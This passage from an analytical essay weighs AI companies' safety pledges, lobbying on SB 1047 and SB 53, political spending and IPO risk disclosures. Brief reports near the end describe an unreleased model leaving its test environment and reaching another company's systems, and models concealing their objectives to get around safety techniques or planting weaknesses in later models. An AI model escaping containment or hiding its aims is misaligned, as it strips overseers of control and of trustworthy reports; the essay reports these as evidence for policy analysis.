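Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund add that the old policy had given the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

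These arguments are serious, but competition was not new. OpenAI and Google were already racing when Anthropic made the promise, which was partly meant to show rivals that restraint was possible. The difference was that Anthropic had become less hopeful that governments would act in time.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, took significant responsibility for the change. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but conceded that people could easily get the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast" and that Anthropic was to blame for this. A critic who commented on the piece on the forum LessWrong was less forgiving. The critic said Anthropic employees had mentioned in conversation that the company might revise the policy as it learned more, but had never said that it would keep its promises only if every other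 company made similar ones.

The timing also gives critics some support. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own aims. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. But Anthropic had already published a report on the danger of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it did not simply avoid addressing the risk.

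Other readers gave the company credit for candor. In the blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi accused Anthropic of giving up on hard commitments but thought it better to break them officially than silently later. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it, mainly because of the Risk Reports. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself.

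Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still commits the company to delay in two situations that could arise once it has a model able to automate most AI research. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until it can match them. If a careless competitor is close behind, which Anthropic considers likely, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

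The non-binding goals have had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reported in October that the company had built an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards, meeting its goal almost three months early. The system had to find at least as much as all the outside hackers in the company's reward program combined. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result, but a company that ignored such goals would have had no need to set one in which it had only "moderate confidence".

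### OpenAI's exception

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pause. Its revised Preparedness Framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

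OpenAI's written policy keeps more of its original promise than Anthropic's does, because it still requires safeguards by default and allows them to be relaxed only as an exception. But OpenAI decides when the exception applies, and the Future of Life Institute notes that OpenAI's leaders can overrule the company's internal safety advisers. Both companies now tie their restraint to what competitors do. If every developer does the same, one careless release can allow all the others to lower their standards.

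Google DeepMind updated its framework twice in 2025 and extended it to cover manipulation, models that pursue aims of their own, and models used inside the company. Its revisions also weakened the framework's central commitment to pausing. The institute's reviewers welcomed the wider coverage but asked the company to reverse the change on pausing.

### What would make a pledge harder to rewrite

A public promise constrains a company only if the company would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. A company that can rewrite the promise first may never have to break it. In the earlier example of two invented firms, each loses 14 in sales by holding back a model, but the concerned firm also avoids harm that it values at 8, so its net loss is 6. If either firm would lose 20 in trust by openly breaking a promise to hold back, and had no other way to escape it, both would keep the promise.

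Now suppose a firm can revise the promise in advance and lose only 5 in trust. Both firms will revise it, even the concerned one, because 5 is less than 6. If the loss is 10, the unconcerned firm still revises but the concerned firm keeps its word, so the audience can tell them apart. If the loss is above 14, both keep the promise. So when a company can revise a promise with little loss of trust, both making it and revising it are weak evidence of whether the company was concerned.

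Companies could make their safety policies harder to revise by applying a weakened rule only to models that they start training at least six months after the change, so that nobody could relax it for the sake of the next launch. They could also require the consent of people with different interests. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the safety policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report, but under the policy it cannot veto changes to the policy.

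Clearer wording would help too, because a company can reinterpret a vague threshold without rewriting it. The White House study recommended that future pledges name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, with a public progress report after, for example, six months. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some developers to publish safety frameworks, which leaves less of the decision to those companies.

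A promise can also be too hard to change. Anthropic's original testing schedule led to hurried tests, and nobody in 2023 knew how to write good rules for the models of 2026. The best arrangement would probably let companies strengthen a rule easily but make weakening one slow or expensive. Since the companies blame each other when they weaken their promises, they could also promise to hold back together, with outsiders checking that all of them did.

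On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the newest joint pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". It asks companies to let outsiders assess them and to have their boards supervise safety independently. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord addresses one weakness of the 2023 commitments, which had no monitoring, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) confirms that it is voluntary.

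Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that voluntary restraint also spreads through hiring. He writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, a good practice can spread without a joint pledge. But Anthropic's promises also help it recruit staff its rivals wanted, which makes the promises weaker evidence of concern.

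On November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic again held back a model, delaying its next frontier release by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The delay shows that a company can wait without a binding promise. But Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors did not treat the delay as a loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Amodei said that he could extend the delay if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, so the decision remains Anthropic's.

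## What the same companies asked of legislators

Companies can't rewrite laws the way Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own pledges, so their lobbying shows how much restraint they were willing to accept from someone else. Between 2022 and 2026, the leading developers took positions on the European Union's AI Act and on two California bills, while Congress considered whether to stop states from regulating AI.

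### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The AI Act sorts systems by risk, and "high risk" systems must meet strict rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Early drafts suggested that all general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's text generator GPT-3, were high risk. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used freedom-of-information requests to find out what OpenAI had told European officials about this.

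Three OpenAI employees met officials in Brussels in June 2022. They said the company knew about the risks and was doing all it could, according to a Commission source, but they did not describe the regulation they wanted. In September, OpenAI sent a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", although customers might use it in high-risk ways.

OpenAI asked lawmakers to drop an amendment that would have classified as high-risk systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work. It preferred to rely on rules for labeling AI content. It also wanted exceptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions, and permission to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for an official assessment. The last request could have made the law safer, but the others would mainly have reduced what it required of companies.

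The European Parliament's version of June 2023 left out the amendment and no longer treated general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave developers of the most powerful models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing copyrighted training material. OpenAI supported putting these models in a separate category. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on model developers, so it isn't clear how much OpenAI's paper contributed to the changes.

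Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. The criticism is fair, because a company loses little when a law requires what it already does. OpenAI could reply that practices were changing quickly and a law might freeze them.

The dates soften the contrast with OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI sent the white paper two months before it launched ChatGPT and eight months before Altman asked the Senate to license the most capable models. It may have changed its mind in between, and a company can consistently want light rules for GPT-3 and strict ones for much stronger systems. It is harder to explain why Altman told reporters in London in May 2023, the month of the Senate hearing, that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act.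 He soon withdrew the warning.

### SB 1047

Altman had also asked the Senate for safety standards and independent audits. California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, contained both. The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers, before training such a model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a detailed safety protocol.

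A developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered disasters such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would check each developer every year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could sue.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on August 21. It said it supported the aim of safe development but wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models, because weapons risks were a matter of national security and state agencies would compete with federal ones for scarce experts. It also warned that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. This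 was nearly right, although OpenAI did object to letting state agencies enforce the safety protocols. It did not say what was wrong with the protocols themselves.

Google and Meta opposed the bill too. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes Google's claim that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta argued that developers would stop publishing their models for free if the law could hold them responsible for everything others did with them. This was a real problem for Meta, which gives its Llama models away and can't control the copies. The final bill solved part of the problem by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled.

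Trade associations went further than most of the companies. In a *Floor Alert* (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of other groups told legislators that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. They compared it to making an engine manufacturer guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around its engine. The comparison was exaggerated, because the bill required only reasonable care and excluded harms to which the model had not materially contributed. The Chamber's objection to the $100 million threshold was stronger, since a cheaper model could be just as dangerous.

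The Chamber also cited the voluntary White House commitments, which many of its members had signed, as a reason to prefer a national approach over a state law. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, joined seven other groups in asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and complained that some of its requirements exceeded even those of the EU's AI Act.

### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic's position was more complicated. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the legislature that it did not support the bill as it stood but would if lawmakers made all of its proposed changes. The most important of them were:

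- to let each company decide what its safety protocol contained, and to punish a poor protocol only if it contributed to an actual catastrophe
- to abolish the planned Frontier Model Division, a new state agency that would have written guidance
- to protect whistleblowers only when they reported false statements about a protocol or a failure to follow it
- to give companies 15 days to report a safety incident, up from 72 hours

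Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safeguards worked. Its leaders had spent months writing its own safety framework, but the company still found many ambiguities when it first applied the framework to a product. It thought state officials with no experience of building AI models would probably do worse. It still wanted the state to be able to act before any harm occurred if a company lied about its safety protocol, failed to follow it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

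Liability after the fact gives a company good incentives only when it can pay for the damage. Suppose a company worth $20 billion could spend $500 million on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. If the disaster would cost the public $1 trillion, the safeguard is worth $10 billion to society. But the company can't lose more than the $20 billion it is worth, so the safeguard saves it only $200 million in expected losses, and it won't buy it. The larger the catastrophe, the further this incentive falls short of the harm, so liability is poorly suited to the very large catastrophes that some AI companies warn about.

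Legislators accepted many of the changes, including dropping the Frontier Model Division. The same day OpenAI sent its letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It agreed with OpenAI that national security was in theory a federal matter, but doubted that Congress would act in time. It also suggested insurance rules as one way to strengthen the incentives, which might help with damage a company could not pay for itself.

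Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years and that Congress would probably act too slowly. It did not ask him to sign the bill, even though no other strong bill was close to becoming law. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

### Fearing a danger and opposing a bill

A company can fear a danger and still think a particular bill would handle it badly. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives this explanation for his "mixed feelings" about SB 1047. He writes that when a company fixes its safety rules in advance, the ones that matter little can easily take up 95% of its effort, while the rules leave out some of the biggest risks. Anthropic could revise its own framework when this happened, but a statute would be much harder to revise.

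Leading AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047 too. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Opposing it is therefore weak evidence that a company was not worried about AI.

How a company opposed the bill is better evidence. A worried opponent still wants the danger dealt with, so it has a reason to identify the clauses it considers harmful and propose replacements. It should also view the bill more favorably when lawmakers accept its changes. Anthropic did both, though it did not endorse the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce ruled out any amendment, so legislators had no way to win its support.

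OpenAI objected that the wrong government was acting. If that was its real reason, it should have pushed for binding rules in Washington. OpenAI named in its letter three federal bills it supported, which it said would back the US AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and strengthen AI education. None of these aims involves the license that Altman had requested a year earlier.

Internal documents would be the best evidence of whether a company's public objections to a bill were sincere. The objections would look insincere if staff had written that the bill would reduce the danger but cost too much, but the company's defense would be much stronger if they had written that it would distract their safety team from more serious problems. Courts and freedom-of-information requests occasionally uncover internal documents, but the documents Perrigo obtained came from the Commission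 and record only what OpenAI told officials.

### SB 53 and the attempt to block state laws

In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the July version as "light-touch". Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents, but the state would set no standard for the protocol. A developer could release a model that posed a catastrophic risk if it explained why, whereas SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

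Senator Scott Wiener's office said SB 53 would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law, so the bill was a fairly direct test of whether they minded being held to those commitments. Legislators then weakened it further. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies withhold their assessments of internally used models from the public, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

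| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted federal rules | Asked for other agreements to count as compliance; welcomed the signed law |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments, then said benefits "likely" outweighed costs | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | Wanted federal law to block state AI laws |
| Meta | Opposed | Wanted federal law to block state AI laws; called SB 53 "a positive step" |
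| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed in any form | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Asked for a veto | Asked for a veto |

In August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed in a letter to Newsom that California treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or the EU's code of practice for AI (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI had lobbied for lighter European rules three years earlier, and was now offering a European code as a substitute for Californian rules. There is a reasonable case for avoiding duplicate paperwork, but a company can negotiate the terms of an agreement with an agency, which it can't do with a statute.

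OpenAI and Meta reacted mildly after the bill became law, but Tech Policy Press notes that industry groups that count some of these companies as members had urged Newsom to veto it. A company can therefore sound cooperative in public while its membership fees help pay for the opposition. Members don't control everything their association does, but a company that supported a bill could at least say publicly that the association did not speak for it.

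Some companies also tried to end state regulation. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among those that pushed for federal preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state ones. In the summer of 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. NOTUS reports that attempts to limit state laws failed twice that year because members of both parties opposed them.

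If Congress replaced the state laws with serious federal rules, preemption would fit OpenAI's earlier argument that weapons risks need expert federal oversight. A moratorium on state laws without federal rules to replace them would leave frontier developers with fewer obligations than before, which is hard to reconcile with that argument.

### The softer tone of 2024 and 2025

Altman's own position on federal oversight changed greatly. In 2023 he called for a licensing agency, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to a *Washington Post* report cited by the Future of Life Institute. In a 2025 blog post, he predicted that living through the singularity would feel "impressive but manageable".

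Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, also sounded more relaxed. In 2023 he had spoken about humanity losing control of AI, but at a summit in Paris in February 2025 he said, "The biggest risk could be missing out." Others did not soften their warnings. Amodei called the same summit a missed opportunity, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind compared AI to nuclear energy, which could be "terribly destructive". A researcher at DeepSeek, which had rarely discussed such risks in public, warned that AI would shake society to its core.

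One explanation is that Altman had become less worried. The blog post supports this more than OpenAI's official statements do. In November 2025, the company still called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and said the whole field might need to slow down as AI came closer to improving itself. The models had also become much more capable since 2023, so by OpenAI's own account the danger was nearer.

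The proposals had changed somewhat. Altman's 2023 plan applied to the few companies at the frontier, and he wanted more freedom for startups. If he was objecting in 2025 to approval for every kind of AI product, the two statements conflict less. But he had once suggested government approval for OpenAI's own models, and SB 53, the main state bill of 2025, required far less.

Politics had changed most. The Biden administration had collected voluntary pledges and issued an executive order on AI safety. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and the Trump administration favored minimal federal oversight. A company that asked for licensing in 2025 would have irritated the government and probably gained nothing. That can explain why Altman stopped asking, though he could have stopped without calling the idea disastrous.

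Anthropic faced the same government, but it changed its requests to legislators more than its warnings about the danger. It campaigned for transparency laws in California and New York. Amodei later said these laws were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". The comparison suggests that political pressure affected both companies, but that a company could respond to it without calling the risk manageable. Anthropic may have had less to lose by continuing to warn, because customers and recruits already associated it with safety.

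### Political money

The companies' disagreement over state laws then moved into elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC launched in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a single national law that would override state rules. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the largest donors. The Brockmans' donations were personal, so they don't establish OpenAI's position, although Greg Brockman helps run the company.

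Leading the Future had announced more than $125 million in fundraising by February 2026 (Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026)). Citation Needed's tracker later showed only $80.8 million in federal filings for the group and its two partisan arms. The larger figure may include pledges, or money for an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors.

A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to the network's nonprofit arm, Public First Action (WYSU 2026). By the end of June, the nonprofit said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) says Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions on the condition that it does not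 spend the money on elections. That condition matters less than it seems, because a gift for advocacy can free other donations for campaigns.

The networks' most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First, the network that wanted more regulation, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

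Both sides became more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and campaign-finance experts suggested that the networks had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Stan puts spending by AI super PACs for the whole cycle at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in close races lost. Groups linked to Leading the Future had spent $4.8 million on one of them, a Senate candidate in South Carolina.

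Meta set up its own committees. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists two dormant ones with $45 million and $20 million, but only $1.9 million in spending, on state races in Texas and Illinois. A large fund can influence legislators without being spent if they know it might be used against them.

These sums are good evidence of which laws the donors wanted, but weaker evidence of why they wanted them. Anthropic's $20 million gift equals less than six hours of sales at the annualized revenue of $30 billion that PBS reported for 2026. Critics cited by Citation Needed suspect that Anthropic expected stricter rules to help its business, and a company with that motive could easily afford the gift even if it weren't worried about AI. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, so financial interest could equally explain its founders' donations, whatever they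 believe about the danger.

### The 2026 proposals and their cost

In June 2026, Amodei argued that transparency was no longer enough. He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed or have it withdrawn, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Companies would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

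Anthropic had opposed most enforcement of this kind two years earlier. But its August 2024 letter to Newsom had predicted that more prescriptive rules might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once developers knew more about which practices worked. Amodei published his essay 22 months later and pointed to Claude Mythos as proof that the danger had arrived. The change looks less opportunistic because Anthropic had predicted it in writing. But Anthropic was also far richer by then and could more easily afford to comply.

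OpenAI moved in the same direction in August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models during training and testing, according to Alex Goryachev. It cited its July disclosure that an unreleased model had left its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. The incident was new evidence of danger, which is a good reason to change a position. But OpenAI also had to explain an embarrassing failure, and would probably have faced calls for such a rule anyway.

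Supporting a law costs a company little if the law is unlikely to pass. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that Amodei's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. If mandatory testing would cost Anthropic $500 million, support that raised the chance of a law by one percentage point would have an expected cost of $5 million. Support for a bill already on a governor's desk might raise the chance by ten points, for an expected cost of $50 million. Endorsing SB 1047 in August 2024 would therefore have been stronger evidence of concern than publishing an essay in 2026, when public hostility to AI had also made regulation more popular.

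If the proposals became law, the largest developers would pay first, because only they train models above the threshold. Among them, the burden would be heavier for those that spend less on training. A $20 million round of tests adds 2% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but 20% to the cost of one that took $100 million. OpenAI made a similar point about state rules in 2025, when it asked California to spare startups: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot" (OpenAI). A high threshold would protect startups, but not a smaller company trying to catch up with the leaders.

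Amodei's essay leaves open whether a government agency or authorized private firms would do the testing, and does not specify who would pay them. If developers chose and paid their own testers, the testers would have a reason to please them. Public funding would avoid that but move the cost to taxpayers.

The worst potential outcome for Anthropic is a blocked release. The company was already in a dispute with the Trump administration, which forced it to withdraw two models that same month. Amodei asked for the new power to cover only the four dangers and to include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Even so, he was proposing to give a hostile government the legal power to stop Anthropic's products, and a company that wanted only to look responsible could have proposed something safer.

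## Risk warnings in filings to investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must list the most significant risks to its business, first in the prospectus for the share sale and then every year in its annual report. Amodei, by contrast, could choose when to publish his proposals to legislators and what to leave out of them.

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) explains that false or incomplete filings can lead to private lawsuits, criminal charges or action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in its 2024 fiscal year and obtained $8.2 billion in financial remedies. Shareholders have already sued companies for telling them too little about the risks of using AI.

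Omitting a fact breaks the law only if the fact is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would have wanted to know it. Lawyers can't be sure in advance what a court will consider material, so they tend to include anything that might be. A warning also helps a company defend itself if its shares fall after an accident, because it can show that it told investors such an accident was possible. This defense is stronger when the warning was specific, and it may fail if the company described something as merely possible after it had already happened.

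Suppose, with invented numbers, that another warning paragraph costs $5,000 in lawyers' time and has a one in 10,000 chance of defeating a $1 billion lawsuit. It saves the company $100,000 on average, so the lawyers add it even if nobody at the company worries about the danger. The risk factors therefore reflect what lawyers think could matter in court more than what executives fear.

Listing a risk in a filing is weak evidence that a company is concerned about it. If half the companies facing a danger are concerned about it, and 98% of those companies and 90% of the others would list it, then a company that lists it has a 52% chance of being concerned, compared with 17% for one that doesn't. But filings are fairly good evidence about facts, because a company takes a legal risk if it hides an incident or makes one up. The SEC has also fined companies for false or misleading statements about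 their AI, which should discourage companies from inventing a danger to make their products sound powerful.

### The spread of AI warnings since 2018

Microsoft was among the first large companies to warn investors about its own AI. In its annual report for the year to June 2018, it said that algorithms might be flawed and data biased, and that AI with controversial effects on privacy, human rights or jobs could damage its reputation. Google's parent company, Alphabet, added a shorter warning to its report for 2018, about eight months after Google published its AI principles. It said that products using AI could raise new ethical, technological and legal problems, which might hurt its brands and revenue.

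Both companies were naming much the same dangers in public at the time. Because risk factors are meant to tell investors how a company could lose money, the filings described harm to other people as a financial risk to the company. Neither company warned investors about losing control of AI, although Microsoft had raised that question in its book the same year.

Three studies show how many companies now warn about AI risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues searched US annual reports for words such as "machine learning", then read a smaller sample closely. In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to sort passages from British annual reports. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked at the world's largest companies and included other public documents, such as AI ethics principles.

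| | US annual reports | British annual reports | World's 1,000 largest companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | More than 30,000 reports from over 7,000 companies | 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies | 539 documents from 200 companies |
| AI risk at the start | 4% of companies (2020) | 2.8% of reports (2020) | Not measured |
| AI risk most recently | 43% of companies (2024) | 41.2% of reports (2025) | 38% of companies (early 2026, estimated) |
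| How specific | Many generic, or without detail on safeguards | 4.3% of all reports rated substantive | Not graded |

In the US study, 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business. They made up about three in five of the companies that gave any warning about AI. Some may have been thinking of criminals or competitors who use AI, and others may have copied a paragraph that other companies were adding. The study also closely examined 444 sentences from 50 companies. Legal and competitive risks came up most often, and attention to cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI was growing.

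British companies mostly added their warnings after ChatGPT's release. The share of reports that mentioned AI risk tripled from 9.8% in 2023 to 30.4% in 2024. It seems more likely that boards and their advisers all began asking about AI at once than that so many businesses each ran into a new danger within a year.

Jaworski and Sutton also graded how much a reader could learn from each warning. Their example of the lowest grade, boilerplate, is "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business". A moderate warning names an area, such as the cost of complying with AI regulation, without explaining how the problem would arise or what the company is doing about it. A substantive warning explains both. In their example, a company has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a certain date.

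Only 4.3% of British reports in 2025 reached the top grade, or about one in ten of those that mentioned AI risk. The grading is a little harsh, because the researchers gave each report the grade that was most common among its passages. A report with two specific warnings and five vague ones would count as vague. But they also found only seven reports in the entire collection that described actual harm from AI. The companies may have suffered little harm, or they may not have wanted to write about it. Under official British guidance, companies should describe risks specific to them, but following the guidance is voluntary.

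### What the largest companies leave out

Saeri and colleagues examined the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They found that 32% of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, plus or minus eight points, which implies about 65% of the smaller 900.

The three studies counted different things. Saeri and colleagues looked for 24 kinds of risk from AI, such as discrimination and fraud. A bank that warned only that its rivals might make better use of AI would count as mentioning AI risk in the US study, but probably not in theirs. It is also hard to tell why a company doesn't mention AI risk. It may be managing a risk without publishing anything about it, or it may have little exposure, as a cement maker might.

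Omissions by developers of general-purpose AI are harder to excuse, because these companies are best placed to know whether their models pursue aims that nobody intended. In the sample, 85% of them acknowledged that AI can discriminate, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. Almost no company of any kind acknowledged that competition might lead developers to neglect safety, a risk that a panel of 272 experts had judged among the most severe. The sample doesn't include Anthropic or OpenAI, because neither had listed its shares when the researchers drew it up in December 2025.

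The researchers want companies to report on a standard list of AI risks. They point out that after the United Kingdom made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar firms elsewhere in Europe. Reporting rules may work less well for AI, since companies can measure carbon dioxide in tons but have no agreed way to measure misalignment. In the US, earlier studies of climate and cybersecurity reporting found that companies tended to say too little until regulators stepped in. Companies then wrote more about cybersecurity, though researchers still disagree about whether what they wrote was more useful.

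### Anthropic's 93 pages

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its prospectus. By September, after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had parodied the risk factors the prospectus might list. In the parody, the company could not guarantee that its products wouldn't cause civilization to collapse. Anthropic published the real prospectus on October 26.

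Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to the Associated Press story *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI before its own share sale in June, had 38 pages of risk factors in a filing of more than 250. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) compares the 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing with the 15,600 in Meta's when it first sold shares, as Facebook, in 2012.

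These comparisons are less impressive than they look. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines are not seen as an extinction risk, used 50,400 words. US annual reports have also grown longer and more repetitive, so some of the gap between Anthropic and Meta may exist because Anthropic filed in 2026 and Meta in 2012. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks before going public (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

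The filing's content is more unusual than its length. In the passage that drew the most attention, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from sufficiently advanced AI without appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misused it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the full sentence. Mills writes that no company in modern history had gone to such extremes in a filing of this kind.

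The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it played down the danger to sound like a normal company. His criticism of the wording is fair, because Anthropic reported that concerns existed without adopting them as its own view. Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, but an investor could not guess that from the sentence in the filing.

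Before the filing, The State of AI, a website about the industry, had argued that candor would soon have legal consequences it hadn't had before, because a company is legally responsible for the risk factors it files. The filing's cautious wording fits that prediction. But Anthropic as a company may not share its chief executive's view, and its lawyers would have struggled to defend any particular probability.

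Anthropic also warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). If one of its models caused a disaster, the victims could cite years of speeches and essays as proof that the company had known what might happen. Talking about extinction may therefore carry more legal risk than it first seems to, though still much less than admitting a fault in a current product.

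### Oversight and insurance

The warnings about oversight are more concrete. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in later models. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

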